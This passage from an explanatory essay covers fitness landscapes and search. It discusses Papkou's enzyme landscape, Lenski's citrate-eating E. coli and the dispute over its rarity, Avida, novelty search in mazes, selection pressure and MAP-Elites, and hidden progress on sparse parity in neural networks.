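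Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, tested this on dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The antibiotic trimethoprim targets this enzyme, and certain mutations in it make the bacteria resistant. Papkou and colleagues edited nine DNA letters, which encode three neighbouring amino acids, into all 4^9 = 262,144 combinations. They grew the bacteria with trimethoprim in six parallel cultures and sequenced the DNA before and after to see which variants had become more common. This gave them fitness values for 99.7% of the variants.

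About 93% of the measured variants did not work. The remaining 18,000 or so lie close together. The link counts that Papkou and colleagues report imply that a working variant has on average about 18 working neighbours out of a possible 27. If working variants were scattered at random, it would have fewer than two. Many of these neighbours encode the same protein, and some are less fit than the original, so the figure is not exactly Maynard Smith's fN. Even so, it leaves little doubt that this enzyme has the kind of network he predicted.

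The network has 514 peaks, and 408 of them are less fit than the enzyme's ordinary version. Only 74 are high peaks, with at least a hundred times the ordinary resistance to trimethoprim. Still, 76.5% of a million simulated climbs from random starting variants reached a high peak, after fewer than six mutations on average. Papkou and colleagues also simulated 2,600 populations with realistic sizes and mutation rates for 100,000 generations, and 73.1% reached a high peak.

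The high peaks are easy to reach because their slopes are wide. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares them to Mount Fuji rather than the Matterhorn. A typical high peak has an uphill path from 69% of the variants in the landscape, compared with only 28 variants for a typical low peak.

All 74 high peaks have one of two chemically similar amino acids, aspartate or glutamate, at the middle position. In most successful climbs, the variant acquired one of these first and then improved at the other two positions. Climbs from the same starting variant ended on an average of about 30 different high peaks. Evolution on this landscape is therefore fairly likely to produce high resistance, but which sequence produces it depends largely on chance.

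Papkou and colleagues calculated these percentages for only the largest connected part of the landscape, which has 52% of the variants. Almost all of the rest do not work and have no working neighbour, so they form a plateau. If climbs from those variants counted as failures, the share of simulated climbs that reach a high peak would fall from 76.5% to about 40%. Leaving them out is reasonable for evolution from an existing enzyme, but not for a search that begins with random sequences.

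The ruggedness of the landscape is also debatable. Each variant has 27 neighbours, so if its fitness were independent of theirs, one variant in 28 would be a peak. Papkou and colleagues found 514 peaks, which is not far from the 640 or so this would predict among the working variants, but far below the more than 9,000 it would predict in the full set. By contrast, *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* reports relatively few local optima and only small departures from additive effects in a three-position landscape of the same enzyme. The two descriptions may differ mainly in how they count variants that do not work.

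Other studies have also found that high fitness can be easy to reach despite epistasis. In another study of dihydrofolate reductase, described in *How far can you go?*, D'Costa and colleagues found extensive epistasis, but evolution could still reach the highest peak from most starting sequences. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) report the same combination for a protein that controls gene activity in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*. Wagner also worked on the 2023 study, so the two results are not fully independent.

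Papkou and colleagues caution that other genes may behave differently, especially where amino acids depend more strongly on one another. Nine letters are also too few to test how search time grows with length. The experiment tried all 262,144 combinations, and a blind search could do the same, but a gene of 1,000 letters has about 10^602 versions.

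## Bacteria that evolved to eat citrate

Papkou and colleagues built every variant of the nine DNA letters they studied in advance. An evolving population has to wait for mutations to happen, and a useful one can disappear before it spreads. The best-known study of such waits began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from two strains that differ only in a harmless marker.

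Each population lives in a flask with 10 millilitres of liquid and a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of the liquid into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, over about 6.6 generations, until the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can revive later. The experiment had passed 80,000 generations by 2024 (Zion, Katz and Hershberg, 2024, *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*).

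The liquid also contains citrate, which holds about twelve times as much carbon as the glucose. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, traces the large amount to a recipe from around 1950, whose inventor had found that citrate helped penicillin kill bacteria. *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because its gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, *citT*, is switched off. Microbiologists use this inability to tell *E. coli* from other species. Before Lenski's experiment, the only published report of a spontaneous mutant that could grow on citrate in oxygen came from the geneticist Barry Hall in 1982.

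### A cloudy flask

In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one of the twelve flasks was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case of this, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks it was cloudy again, and the cloudiness peaked at about ten times that of the other flasks. The bacteria grew on citrate, and they had mutations known only from this population, so they were not contaminants. According to Blount, weak citrate users had appeared just before generation 31,500, and strong ones became the majority shortly after generation 33,000.

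The long wait had two possible explanations. The trait might need a single, extremely rare mutation and so be equally likely to appear at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it more likely. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested this by reviving bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones (descendants of single cells) from the first 15,000 generations. Clones from later generations evolved the trait significantly more often. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports the same pattern in all three rounds of replays.

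The ancestor produced no successes, which puts its rate below about one in 2.8 trillion cells with 95% confidence, a rarity of at least 41 bits. That result alone would fit either explanation. The evidence for earlier helpful mutations comes from the difference between early and late clones, and Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one such mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. This *potentiation*, as they call it, made the trait possible to find but still very rare, even in the late clones.

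Replays can also show that an outcome was less inevitable than it looked. After the citrate users took over most of the flask, other bacteria lived alongside them for more than 10,000 generations, feeding on glucose and the citrate users' waste, but died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) tested their expectation that better-adapted citrate users had driven out the other bacteria. They restarted the population 20 times from generation 43,500 and 20 times from generation 40,000, and the other bacteria survived in all 40 replays. They concluded that a rare accident, probably a laboratory disturbance, had caused the extinction.

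### The mutations behind the trait

*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) identifies the mutation that first produced the trait. A cell accidentally duplicated a stretch of DNA that includes *citT*, which placed one copy of the gene behind a *promoter* (a DNA switch) that is active when oxygen is present. This let the cell make an existing protein in the presence of oxygen, so the trait did not require a new one.

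The duplication alone gives only very weak growth. The CitT protein brings in a six-carbon citrate molecule by sending out a smaller molecule, such as four-carbon succinate. A later mutation switched on another transporter, DctA, which takes the succinate back in. The bacteria also gained extra copies of the new *citT* arrangement, which strengthened the trait further.

*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015) reports that strains with only the duplication and the DctA mutation can use citrate fully. The earlier mutations are therefore not essential to the finished trait, but they seem to have mattered because the population could not reach it by this two-step route without them. The paper links this partly to citrate synthase, an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. This is a form of epistasis, since a duplication's benefit can depend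 on the rest of the cell's metabolism.

Blount found that three lineages had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the ability to eat citrate appeared, and that all three included bacteria able to evolve it in replays. He inferred that potentiation took several mutations. Dependence on earlier mutations may be common. Zion and colleagues kept five other *E. coli* populations without fresh food for years and found 268 genes or other DNA regions that had mutated repeatedly in separate lineages. Mutations in 91 of these tended to occur together with mutations in at least one other. Evolution in those populations was still highly repeatable, so an outcome that depends on earlier mutations can be likely if those mutations are likely too.

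### Forty-six mutants

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, suspected that the conditions of Lenski's experiment caused most of the wait. Hall's mutant had appeared within 14 days, in a flask where the bacteria could not use the food he gave them. Van Hofwegen and colleagues therefore tried *direct selection*, where only the desired mutant can grow, whereas in Lenski's flasks the mutant and its parent both grow on glucose every day.

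In one set of experiments, citrate was the only food. In others, the bacteria also had enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations, and the researchers moved them to fresh liquid once a week instead of once a day. Altogether, they obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The fastest appeared after two weekly transfers, or about 12 generations. Bacteria without the *citT* gene never evolved the trait.

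The closest comparison with Lenski's experiment used the same concentration of citrate as his flasks and lasted nine weeks:

| Strain | Flasks | Flasks that produced citrate users |
|---|---|---|
| K-12, a common laboratory strain | 16 | 15 |
| B, a relative of Lenski's strain | 12 | 4 |
| REL606, an ancestor in Lenski's experiment | 12 | 6 |

Half of the REL606 flasks evolved the trait within about 60 generations, compared with 31,500 in Lenski's one successful population. The gap is about 500-fold in generations but only about 75-fold in days, because the bacteria spent most of each week without glucose. The flasks also held five times as much liquid as Lenski's. Only one of the six REL606 mutants arose with glucose, which Lenski used, and the other five arose with glycerol. All six were weak citrate users, so they are comparable to his bacteria at generation 31,500, not to the strong users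 that later clouded the flask.

Even after these allowances, the difference is large. Van Hofwegen and colleagues attribute it to how the transfer schedule affects cells with extra copies of *citT*. Cells duplicate genes fairly often and then lose the copies. If the flask stands for a week, cells with extra copies can grow slowly on citrate after the glucose is gone. As they multiply, the chance that one of them places *citT* behind an active promoter increases. With daily transfers, fresh glucose soon arrives, and the extra copies are a disadvantage for most of the day. The transfer schedule therefore changes the fitness landscape without changing the search space.

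This is a reason to qualify the claim in *Microbial Experimental Evolution* (McDonald, 2019) that the trait is unlikely to have evolved in a short experiment. It probably would not have evolved in a short experiment with daily transfers, but it did evolve within nine weeks when selection favoured the intermediate steps.

### The dispute over rarity

Van Hofwegen and colleagues called the rarity of Lenski's mutant an artifact of the experimental conditions. They also denied that it was a new species or represented new genetic information, since its transporters already existed, but that is a separate question from how long the trait takes to evolve.

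Root-Bernstein and Bernstein later cited the 2016 results in a computer model of Lenski's experiment. Minnich and Hovde (2025) replied in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that the model did not account for a difference between strains. K-12 has a working copy of the gene *dcuS*, but the strain in Lenski's experiment has a broken one and so cannot switch on DctA without a further mutation. They predicted that all twelve populations would quickly have evolved the trait if Lenski had started with K-12.

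Their own explanation gives reason to doubt this. If daily transfers remove cells with extra copies of *citT*, they should also hold K-12 back, but the K-12 flasks had weekly transfers. Minnich and Hovde also write that citrate users appeared after one or two weekly transfers, whereas the 2016 paper lists none before day 40 in the medium equivalent to Lenski's.

By their account, Lenski and others consider the direct-selection results irrelevant to how the trait arose in the long-term experiment. That goes too far, because the results show that a different transfer schedule can make the wait far shorter. But the results do not refute Blount and colleagues, who compared early and late bacteria from one population, because Van Hofwegen and colleagues did not repeat that comparison. Van Hofwegen and colleagues suggested reviving frozen samples from all twelve populations and giving them longer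 between transfers, which would test both explanations at once.

Minnich and Hovde also estimate the chance of switching on *citT* at about 10^-5 and the chance of the DctA mutation at 10^-9 to 10^-10, and put the combined probability at about 10^-14. Lenski's experiment had gone through roughly 10^14 cells by generation 33,000, so on this estimate chance alone would produce about one success. The estimate also fits the early replays, since 17.4 trillion cells would produce only about 0.17 mutants on average. It does not explain why later clones did better. Multiplying the two probabilities also assumes the mutations must occur together, but a cell with the first can leave descendants that acquire the second.

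### What a larger population can speed up

Suppose a cell needs two mutations, and the first has no effect on fitness by itself. Let u1 and u2 be the chances of the two mutations per cell per generation, and N the number of cells. Each generation, about N·u1 cells acquire the first mutation. Most of their lines soon die out by chance, but a line lasts k generations with probability about 1/k. If it does, it has about k members by then and has produced on the order of k² cells in total. The second mutation becomes likely once k² reaches 1/u2, so a line has to last about 1/√u2 generations, and about √u2 of the lines do. If cells with both mutations then take over, successful lines start at a rate of about

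N·u1·√u2

per generation. Take a million cells and a chance of 10^-8 for each mutation. The rate is 10^-6, so the population waits about a million generations, and one ten times as large waits 100,000. If both mutations had to occur in the same cell at once, the million cells would need ten billion generations. A harmless intermediate makes the change 10,000 times faster even though selection does not favour it. The (1+1) EA has no such help on the Jump landscape, because it immediately discards every string in the valley.

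The formula holds when N is well above 1/√u2 and well below 1/u1, which at these rates means between ten thousand and 100 million cells. In smaller populations, the first mutation usually has to spread to every cell by chance before the second appears. This takes about 100 million generations at these rates, whatever the population size. In larger populations, some cells always carry the first mutation, and the wait falls only as 1/√N.

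A harmful intermediate slows the crossing. If the first mutation reduces fitness by 1%, each line of cells carrying it produces only about 100 cells before it disappears. The rate becomes N·u1·u2/0.01, so the million cells need about 100 million generations, a hundred times as long as with a harmless intermediate.

This suggests how Minnich and Hovde's estimates could fit the experiment. With u1 = 10^-5, u2 = 10^-9 and ten million cells, a harmless duplication would lead to strong citrate use within about 5,000 generations, and all twelve populations should have it by now. If selection and the loss of extra copies together removed 10% of the duplications each generation, the average wait would be about a million generations. The twelve populations have gone through 80,000 generations each, or 960,000 in total, and the trait has evolved once. One success fits many other rates, so the agreement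 is weak evidence. The calculation does show that the wait can be very long when the first mutation is common but soon lost from the population. Potentiating mutations could have shortened the wait by making the duplication less harmful.

### Diminishing returns

Larger populations help much less when many beneficial mutations are available at once. Bacteria that do not exchange genes cannot combine beneficial mutations that arise in different cells. Instead, the descendants of those cells compete, which slows the spread of beneficial mutations, and most of the mutations disappear because a rival line does better. McDonald calls this *clonal interference*.

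Michael Desai and Daniel Fisher calculated its effect in 2007. In their model every beneficial mutation has the same advantage s, and such mutations occur at rate U per cell per generation. When many compete, fitness increases per generation by about

s² × (2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)) / (ln(s/U))²

The population size N appears only inside a logarithm. For an advantage of 1% and a rate of one beneficial mutation per 100,000 cells, the formula gives:

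| Number of cells | Fitness gain per 1,000 generations |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.4% |
| 100 million | 4.3% |
| 1 billion | 5.3% |
| 10 billion | 6.3% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of cells adds about one percentage point, so a hundred times as many cells raise the speed by only 57%. A population of 1,000 cells rarely has two beneficial mutations spreading at the same time, so doubling its size would roughly double its speed. It gains about 0.2% per 1,000 generations.

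Clonal interference may also have delayed citrate use. McDonald notes that adaptation in such experiments is fast at first and then slows. Early on, a cell that gained a little from citrate would have competed with cells whose growth on glucose had improved much more. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues argue in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that citrate use depended on the population keeping the potential to evolve it until this competition had subsided. If so, strong selection for growth on glucose would have worked against citrate use for thousands of generations, even though citrate was by far the larger food source.

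## Digital organisms and maze robots

In a computer simulation, researchers can switch the reward for each intermediate step on or off and rerun evolution to see whether the final trait still appears, which biologists can rarely do with living organisms. Lenski and three colleagues did this in Avida, software in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time.

### Nine rewards or one

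In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started every population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen of these instructions made the program copy itself, and the other 35 did nothing. Random errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions during copying, so about one copy in five had a mutation. Each new program landed on a grid next to its parent or in its parent's place and overwrote whatever was there.

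Programs that performed logic functions on 32-bit strings ran faster and so copied themselves sooner. The hardest of the nine functions was EQU, short for "equals", which compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's only built-in logic instruction is nand, and EQU needs at least five nands, along with other instructions that move the data around. The reward doubled with each nand that a function required, from a twofold speedup for the simplest functions to a 32-fold speedup for EQU. An answer with even one wrong bit earned nothing.

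EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46%) when all nine functions earned rewards. It evolved in none of 50 when only EQU earned a reward, even though these populations tested more programs, about 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million. EQU may still have been possible without rewards for the simpler functions, but the chance of it evolving in each population was probably below 6%. If the chance were 6%, all 50 populations would fail about 5% of the time.

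No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions in all 36 possible combinations and ran ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%) overall. They describe this rate as only slightly below the original 46%, but the difference is close to statistical significance, so removing rewards may have made EQU somewhat harder to evolve.

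### Harmful steps on the way to EQU

Avida records every ancestor, so Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful population's ancestry mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step that changed the program. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half.

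One of those two mutations came immediately before EQU. It destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, a function that had doubled its speed. Only two programs ever had this damaged version. The next mutation produced EQU and also destroyed AND, a function that had quadrupled the program's speed. After both mutations, the total reward was about four times what it had been before either.

To test whether the harm was a coincidence, Lenski and colleagues undid the first, harmful mutation in the program that had just gained EQU. EQU disappeared, which showed that it depended on that mutation and that the lineage had crossed a narrow fitness valley. An algorithm that rejects every worse copy, such as the (1+1) EA, would have discarded the mutation.

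In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. Lenski and colleagues did not test whether EQU also depended on earlier harmful steps, so more than three populations may have needed one.

EQU also appeared suddenly, because one mutation took the program from no reward for EQU to the full reward. In the traced population, the new function depended on 35 instructions. Of these, 27 had been added since the ancestor, and 26 of those were in place before the last mutation. Many were already in use for simpler functions. Someone who tested only for EQU would have recorded no progress for 110 steps and missed considerable progress on the simpler functions.

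### Did the designers choose the answer?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a complex function that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires complex functions to be built this way, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not useful.

The reply successfully answers the claim that mutation and selection cannot build a function that needs dozens of parts. The rewards were also less contrived than the objection implies. Programs earned them for correctly computing any logic function of one or two inputs except plain copying, whatever instructions they used. Dawkins's program compared each string with a finished phrase, whereas the 23 populations reached EQU with different programs that needed between 17 and 43 instructions.

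Avida's designers decided to reward each simpler function, and by how much, so Avida is no better evidence than Dawkins's program of how often natural selection favors intermediate stages. In the citrate replays, biologists instead had to infer from the bacteria's history what had made the trait easier to evolve.

### Robots in dead ends

A reward for partial success can also lead a search away from its goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. Fitness measured how close the robot was to the exit when time ran out.

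Both mazes had dead ends that ran towards the exit. A robot stuck in one scored better than a robot on the right path that was still far from the exit. The harder maze required a long detour through low-scoring areas, which made it a deceptive landscape like Trap.

Lehman and Stanley compared this score with *novelty search*, which ignores the exit and rewards robots for ending up somewhere new. The novelty of a robot x is its average distance from the k most similar robots, chosen from the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries:

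novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i), for i = 1 to k

Here, the distance depends only on where two robots finished. The first robot to finish in a dead end gets a high novelty score, but after several have finished there, the next one gets a low score. Robots that get around a wall reach parts of the maze where no others have finished, so they score higher and leave more offspring.

A control group bred robots at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robots tested in each run:

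| What selection rewarded | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

(The paper elsewhere gives four successes for closeness on the harder maze.) Selecting for closeness helped on the easier maze, although novelty search needed only about a third as many tests. On the harder maze, selecting for closeness worked no better than ignoring it.

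Novelty search relied on some information about the task. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by their finishing positions, which also determine whether a robot has solved the maze. When they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the harder maze in just 11 of 40 runs. That description treats robots in opposite parts of the maze as the same if they are equally far from the exit, so it can hide the stepping stones.

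The outer walls also helped. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, robots could wander into unlimited empty space, where every new spot counted as novel. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, and selection by the closeness score succeeded in 2.

The number of measurements used to describe a behaviour seems to matter less to novelty search than the number of useless new behaviours available. With the walls in place, novelty search still solved the harder maze consistently when each robot's behaviour was recorded as a list of 200 positions instead of one. But *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) cites other work in which novelty search did poorly in very large behaviour spaces. Lehman and Stanley also warn against taking their results as proof that rewarding novelty is generally better.

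### Measuring selection pressure

How strongly a search favours high scorers is a separate choice from what it rewards. In *truncation selection*, the search ranks the population and breeds only from the best fraction, such as the top 10%. In *tournament selection*, it draws s candidates at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until the next generation is full. Increasing s makes selection stronger.

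*Selection intensity* (I) is how much selection raises the average score in one generation, measured in standard deviations of the population's scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, I is about 0.56 for tournaments of two and 1.54 for tournaments of ten.

On a smooth slope, higher intensity means a faster climb. Take OneMax with 100 bits, where the score is the number of ones. A random population averages 50 ones with a standard deviation of 5, so the first round of selection adds about 2.8 ones with tournaments of two and 7.7 with tournaments of ten. The gains shrink as the strings become more alike. Adding them up gives a formula that *Let's Get Ready to Rumble* credits to Miller and Goldberg, where n is the number of bits:

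generations ≈ π√n / (2I)

The formula gives 28 generations with tournaments of two and 10 with tournaments of ten. It assumes that crossover keeps mixing the population's bits and that the population is large enough not to lose good bits by chance.

The cost of strong selection appears in the *takeover time*, the number of generations until copies of the best candidate fill the population, starting from one copy and without any mutation. Goldberg and Deb (1991), in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived it for tournaments. Let Q be the share of the population that is not a copy of the best candidate. A tournament misses the best candidate only if all s draws come from that share, so the share in the next generation is Q^s. In a population of N it starts at 1 − 1/N, and after t generations it is

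(1 − 1/N)^(s^t)

Goldberg and Deb count the takeover as complete when only one other candidate is left, so this share equals 1/N. Solving for t gives approximately

t ≈ (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

For a population of 1,000, the numerator is 6.9 + 1.9, or 8.8. Dividing by ln 2 gives about 13 generations for tournaments of two, and dividing by ln 10 gives about 4 for tournaments of ten.

A related measure is the *loss of diversity*, which Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, describe as the proportion of individuals that selection does not pick to reproduce. Even random selection passes over about 37% of a large population in each generation, because some members are never drawn. The following table puts the measures side by side for a population of 1,000:

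| Tournament size | Selection intensity | Generations to climb 100-bit OneMax | Takeover time in generations | Share that leaves no copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 28 | 12.8 | 43% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 15 | 6.4 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 3.8 | 73% |

On OneMax, losing these candidates hardly matters, because the best string lies uphill from all of them. In a landscape with a valley, a lost candidate may have been the only one crossing it. If such a candidate scores better than only 30% of the population, tournaments of two leave it with 0.6 copies per generation on average, so its descendants have a fair chance of surviving for a few generations and gaining the next helpful mutation. With tournaments of ten, the average falls to about 0.0002 copies per generation.

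After one variant takes over the population, every candidate is its close relative, and the search can cross a fitness valley only by mutations that start from that one point. *Artificial selection methods from evolutionary computing show promise for directed evolution* describes the same risk for biologists who evolve microbes in the laboratory and breed only from the best variants.

### When selection is too weak

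Weaker selection gives stepping stones more time, but below a certain strength the search cannot keep what it has already found. With tournaments of size s, the best candidate gets about s copies per generation while it is rare. If each copy escapes mutation with probability q, the number of intact copies grows only if

s × q > 1

With an average of m mutations per copy, q is about e^(−m), so m must stay below ln s. The limit is about 0.69 mutations per copy for tournaments of two and 2.3 for tournaments of ten. If each position has a 1% chance of a copying error, tournaments of two can maintain a string of up to about 69 positions, and tournaments of ten up to about 230.

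This limit is the *error threshold*, which the chemist Manfred Eigen described for self-copying molecules in 1971. Beyond it, errors destroy the best candidate faster than selection can copy it, and the population drifts back towards lower scores. The calculation assumes that every mutation is harmful and almost none is reversed. If some are harmless, a search can tolerate a higher mutation rate. Avida stayed within the limit. About 80% of the ancestor's copies had no mutation, so a function that doubled a program's speed could spread.

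Weak selection does not preserve diversity indefinitely either, because chance alone can make a population uniform, as Gulayeva and colleagues point out. If a population of 1,000 breeds entirely at random, it takes about 2,000 generations on average before every member descends from a single original member. This is far slower than a takeover with tournaments of two, which takes 13 generations, but under random breeding chance determines which line survives.

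### Islands and archives

A search can also select strongly but limit which candidates compete with each other. In an *island model*, several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few members. A winner can take over its island within a few generations, while different candidates survive on the others.

Islands that never exchange members are equivalent to repeated runs. If each had the 3-in-40 success rate of the closeness score on the harder maze, ten of them would produce at least one success about 54% of the time, using ten times the computing of a single run. Exchanging members can improve on this when islands find different parts of a solution that crossover can join. Goldberg and Deb explain the benefit of parallel populations this way, but they caution that the approach does not work for every problem because some parts are hard to separate and recombine. Islands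 also share the same score, so a deceptive score can trap all of them.

Another method places candidates on a grid where each competes only with its neighbours. A good candidate then has to spread from cell to cell, so it takes over the population more slowly. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) treats selection pressure as the inverse of takeover time, since a slow takeover lets worse solutions survive longer. Avida's programs also occupied a grid and placed their offspring nearby, which may have protected some damaged programs from fitter rivals elsewhere.

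Mouret and Clune's *MAP-Elites* keeps an archive of different kinds of candidate. The user first picks a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into cells. The algorithm fills some cells with random candidates and then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the candidate there.
2. It measures the copy's features, to find the cell where it belongs, and its performance.
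3. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy performs better than the current occupant.

A tall, heavy robot therefore competes only with other tall, heavy robots. It can stay in the archive even if it is far slower than the best small robot, and one of its descendants may be a fast robot of some other size. If each cell were a square of the harder maze, a robot on the long detour would stay in the archive no matter how many others were in dead ends closer to the exit.

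Unlike novelty search, MAP-Elites still selects for performance within each cell. Mouret and Clune report that it often finds a better overall solution than standard algorithms, though they describe their data as preliminary. They also cite an experiment in which it found better candidates for individual cells than separate searches devoted to each cell. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves code with language models, uses ideas from island models and MAP-Elites in its program database.

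An archive works only if its features separate the stepping stones from the dead ends. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Two features with ten levels each make 100 cells, and ten such features make ten billion.

Other selection rules protect diversity without named features. *Fitness Uniform Deletion* (2005) describes a rule that removes candidates whose scores are common in the population, so the population cannot collapse into near-identical relatives. The rule's results on deceptive problems depended less on the strength of selection. But *On the Use of Survival Selection Methods for Evolutionary Diversity Optimisation* (2026) finds that choosing survivors for diversity alone makes solutions grow longer quickly and the search more likely to get stuck at a local optimum of diversity.

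### Speed without walking

Lehman and Stanley also evolved controllers to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. Some runs rewarded the distance the robot travelled in 15 seconds, or until it fell. The robot fell over with nearly all the early controllers, and a controller that took it further from the start scored better than one that had begun to swing its legs in rhythm but let it fall sooner. More than 40% of these runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. With novelty search, 80% of runs found a repeating gait, and the best robot covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best robot selected for distance.

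In that experiment, real walking still earned the highest score, so a search that kept more stepping stones could find it. A wider search doesn't help if the unintended behaviour scores best. In work published in 1994, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed on land and found that they could reach high speeds by falling over. The score measured movement without checking how the creature moved. Stronger selection makes this problem worse, because a creature that falls quickly takes over the population sooner. Sims changed the test so that each body settled on the ground before he measured its speed.

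## Neural networks that learn suddenly

Evolutionary searches change candidates at random and find out afterwards whether the change helped. Most neural networks learn by *gradient descent* instead. A network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, and its *loss* measures how far its answers on a batch of examples are from the correct ones. The *gradient* gives the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each training step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

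new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In a network with a million weights, testing a small change to each one separately would take a million tests. Calculus provides all million slopes for roughly the cost of a few.

Plateaus still matter because the slopes there are close to zero. Each batch is a random sample of examples, so chance differences between batches can be far larger than the true slope, and the weights then move mostly at random. But a tiny slope can add up over many steps, so training can make progress on some plateaus that look flat.

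### Three hidden bits out of fifty

In the *sparse parity* task, a network receives a string of n bits and must output whether the number of ones at k particular positions is even or odd. It must learn from examples which positions matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets of positions, so the right set has a rarity of about 14 bits.

Knowing only part of the set doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose the hidden positions are 4, 17 and 32, and a learner has found the first two. The bit at position 32 is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the learner is right half the time, no better than guessing. Scored by accuracy, the 19,600 sets form a landscape like Needle. The hard part is the computation, because a few examples contain enough information to identify the right set. A wrong set gives the wrong answer on about half the examples, so twenty are usually enough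 to rule out every set but the right one.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. With a suitable learning rate, each kind reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least five of 25 runs, for every combination of string length and number of hidden positions they tried. In almost all networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose sharply. They saw the same pattern with three hidden positions out of 50. In two kinds of network, the error instead fell steadily from the start.

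On these small problems, training time grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. The number of possible sets grows similarly. Going from 50 bits to 100 multiplies it by about eight when there are three hidden positions and by 75 when there are six. On longer strings, training time grew even faster.

Gradient descent is therefore no faster than a search through the n^k sets, but it achieves roughly that speed without being given the information that only a few positions matter. A search through sets of every size would have to cover 2^50 of them, or about 10^15. Barak and colleagues point out that a method based on averages over slightly noisy data needs on the order of n^k of those averages, so the networks come fairly close to the limit for that kind of learning. A different algorithm, the ordinary elimination of unknowns in simultaneous equations, avoids this limit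 and finds the hidden positions from about n examples, provided every example has the correct answer.

### Progress that accuracy does not show

Barak and colleagues found strong evidence that a network that stays at 50% accuracy and then suddenly succeeds is not just guessing until it gets lucky. Under random guessing, the first try would be the most likely moment of success, but in a million runs none finished early. The finishing time depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Random guessing would also make a very wide network act like many guessers working in parallel, but the benefit of extra width levelled off in tests with up to three million neurons.

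The gradient contains a faint signal from the start. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the correct answer is the product of the k hidden bits. The slope for the weight on a given position depends on the average of that bit times the answer, over the examples that activate the neuron. If the position is one of the hidden ones, the bit cancels its copy in the answer and leaves a product of k − 1 bits; otherwise the product has k + 1 bits. A neuron that starts with equal weights is active when most bits are +1, and such a majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones.

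The slopes at the hidden positions are therefore steeper, even though accuracy is still at chance. With 4 hidden positions out of 49, the slope at a hidden position is 15 times as steep as elsewhere, but it is still only about 0.0012. Each training example contributes 0, +1 or −1, so averaging the noise down to the size of the signal takes a few hundred thousand examples. This case uses an even number of hidden positions because with an odd number the signal cancels unless the neuron has an offset.

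To measure this hidden progress, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while accuracy stayed flat, and it looked clearly different in a network trained only on noise.

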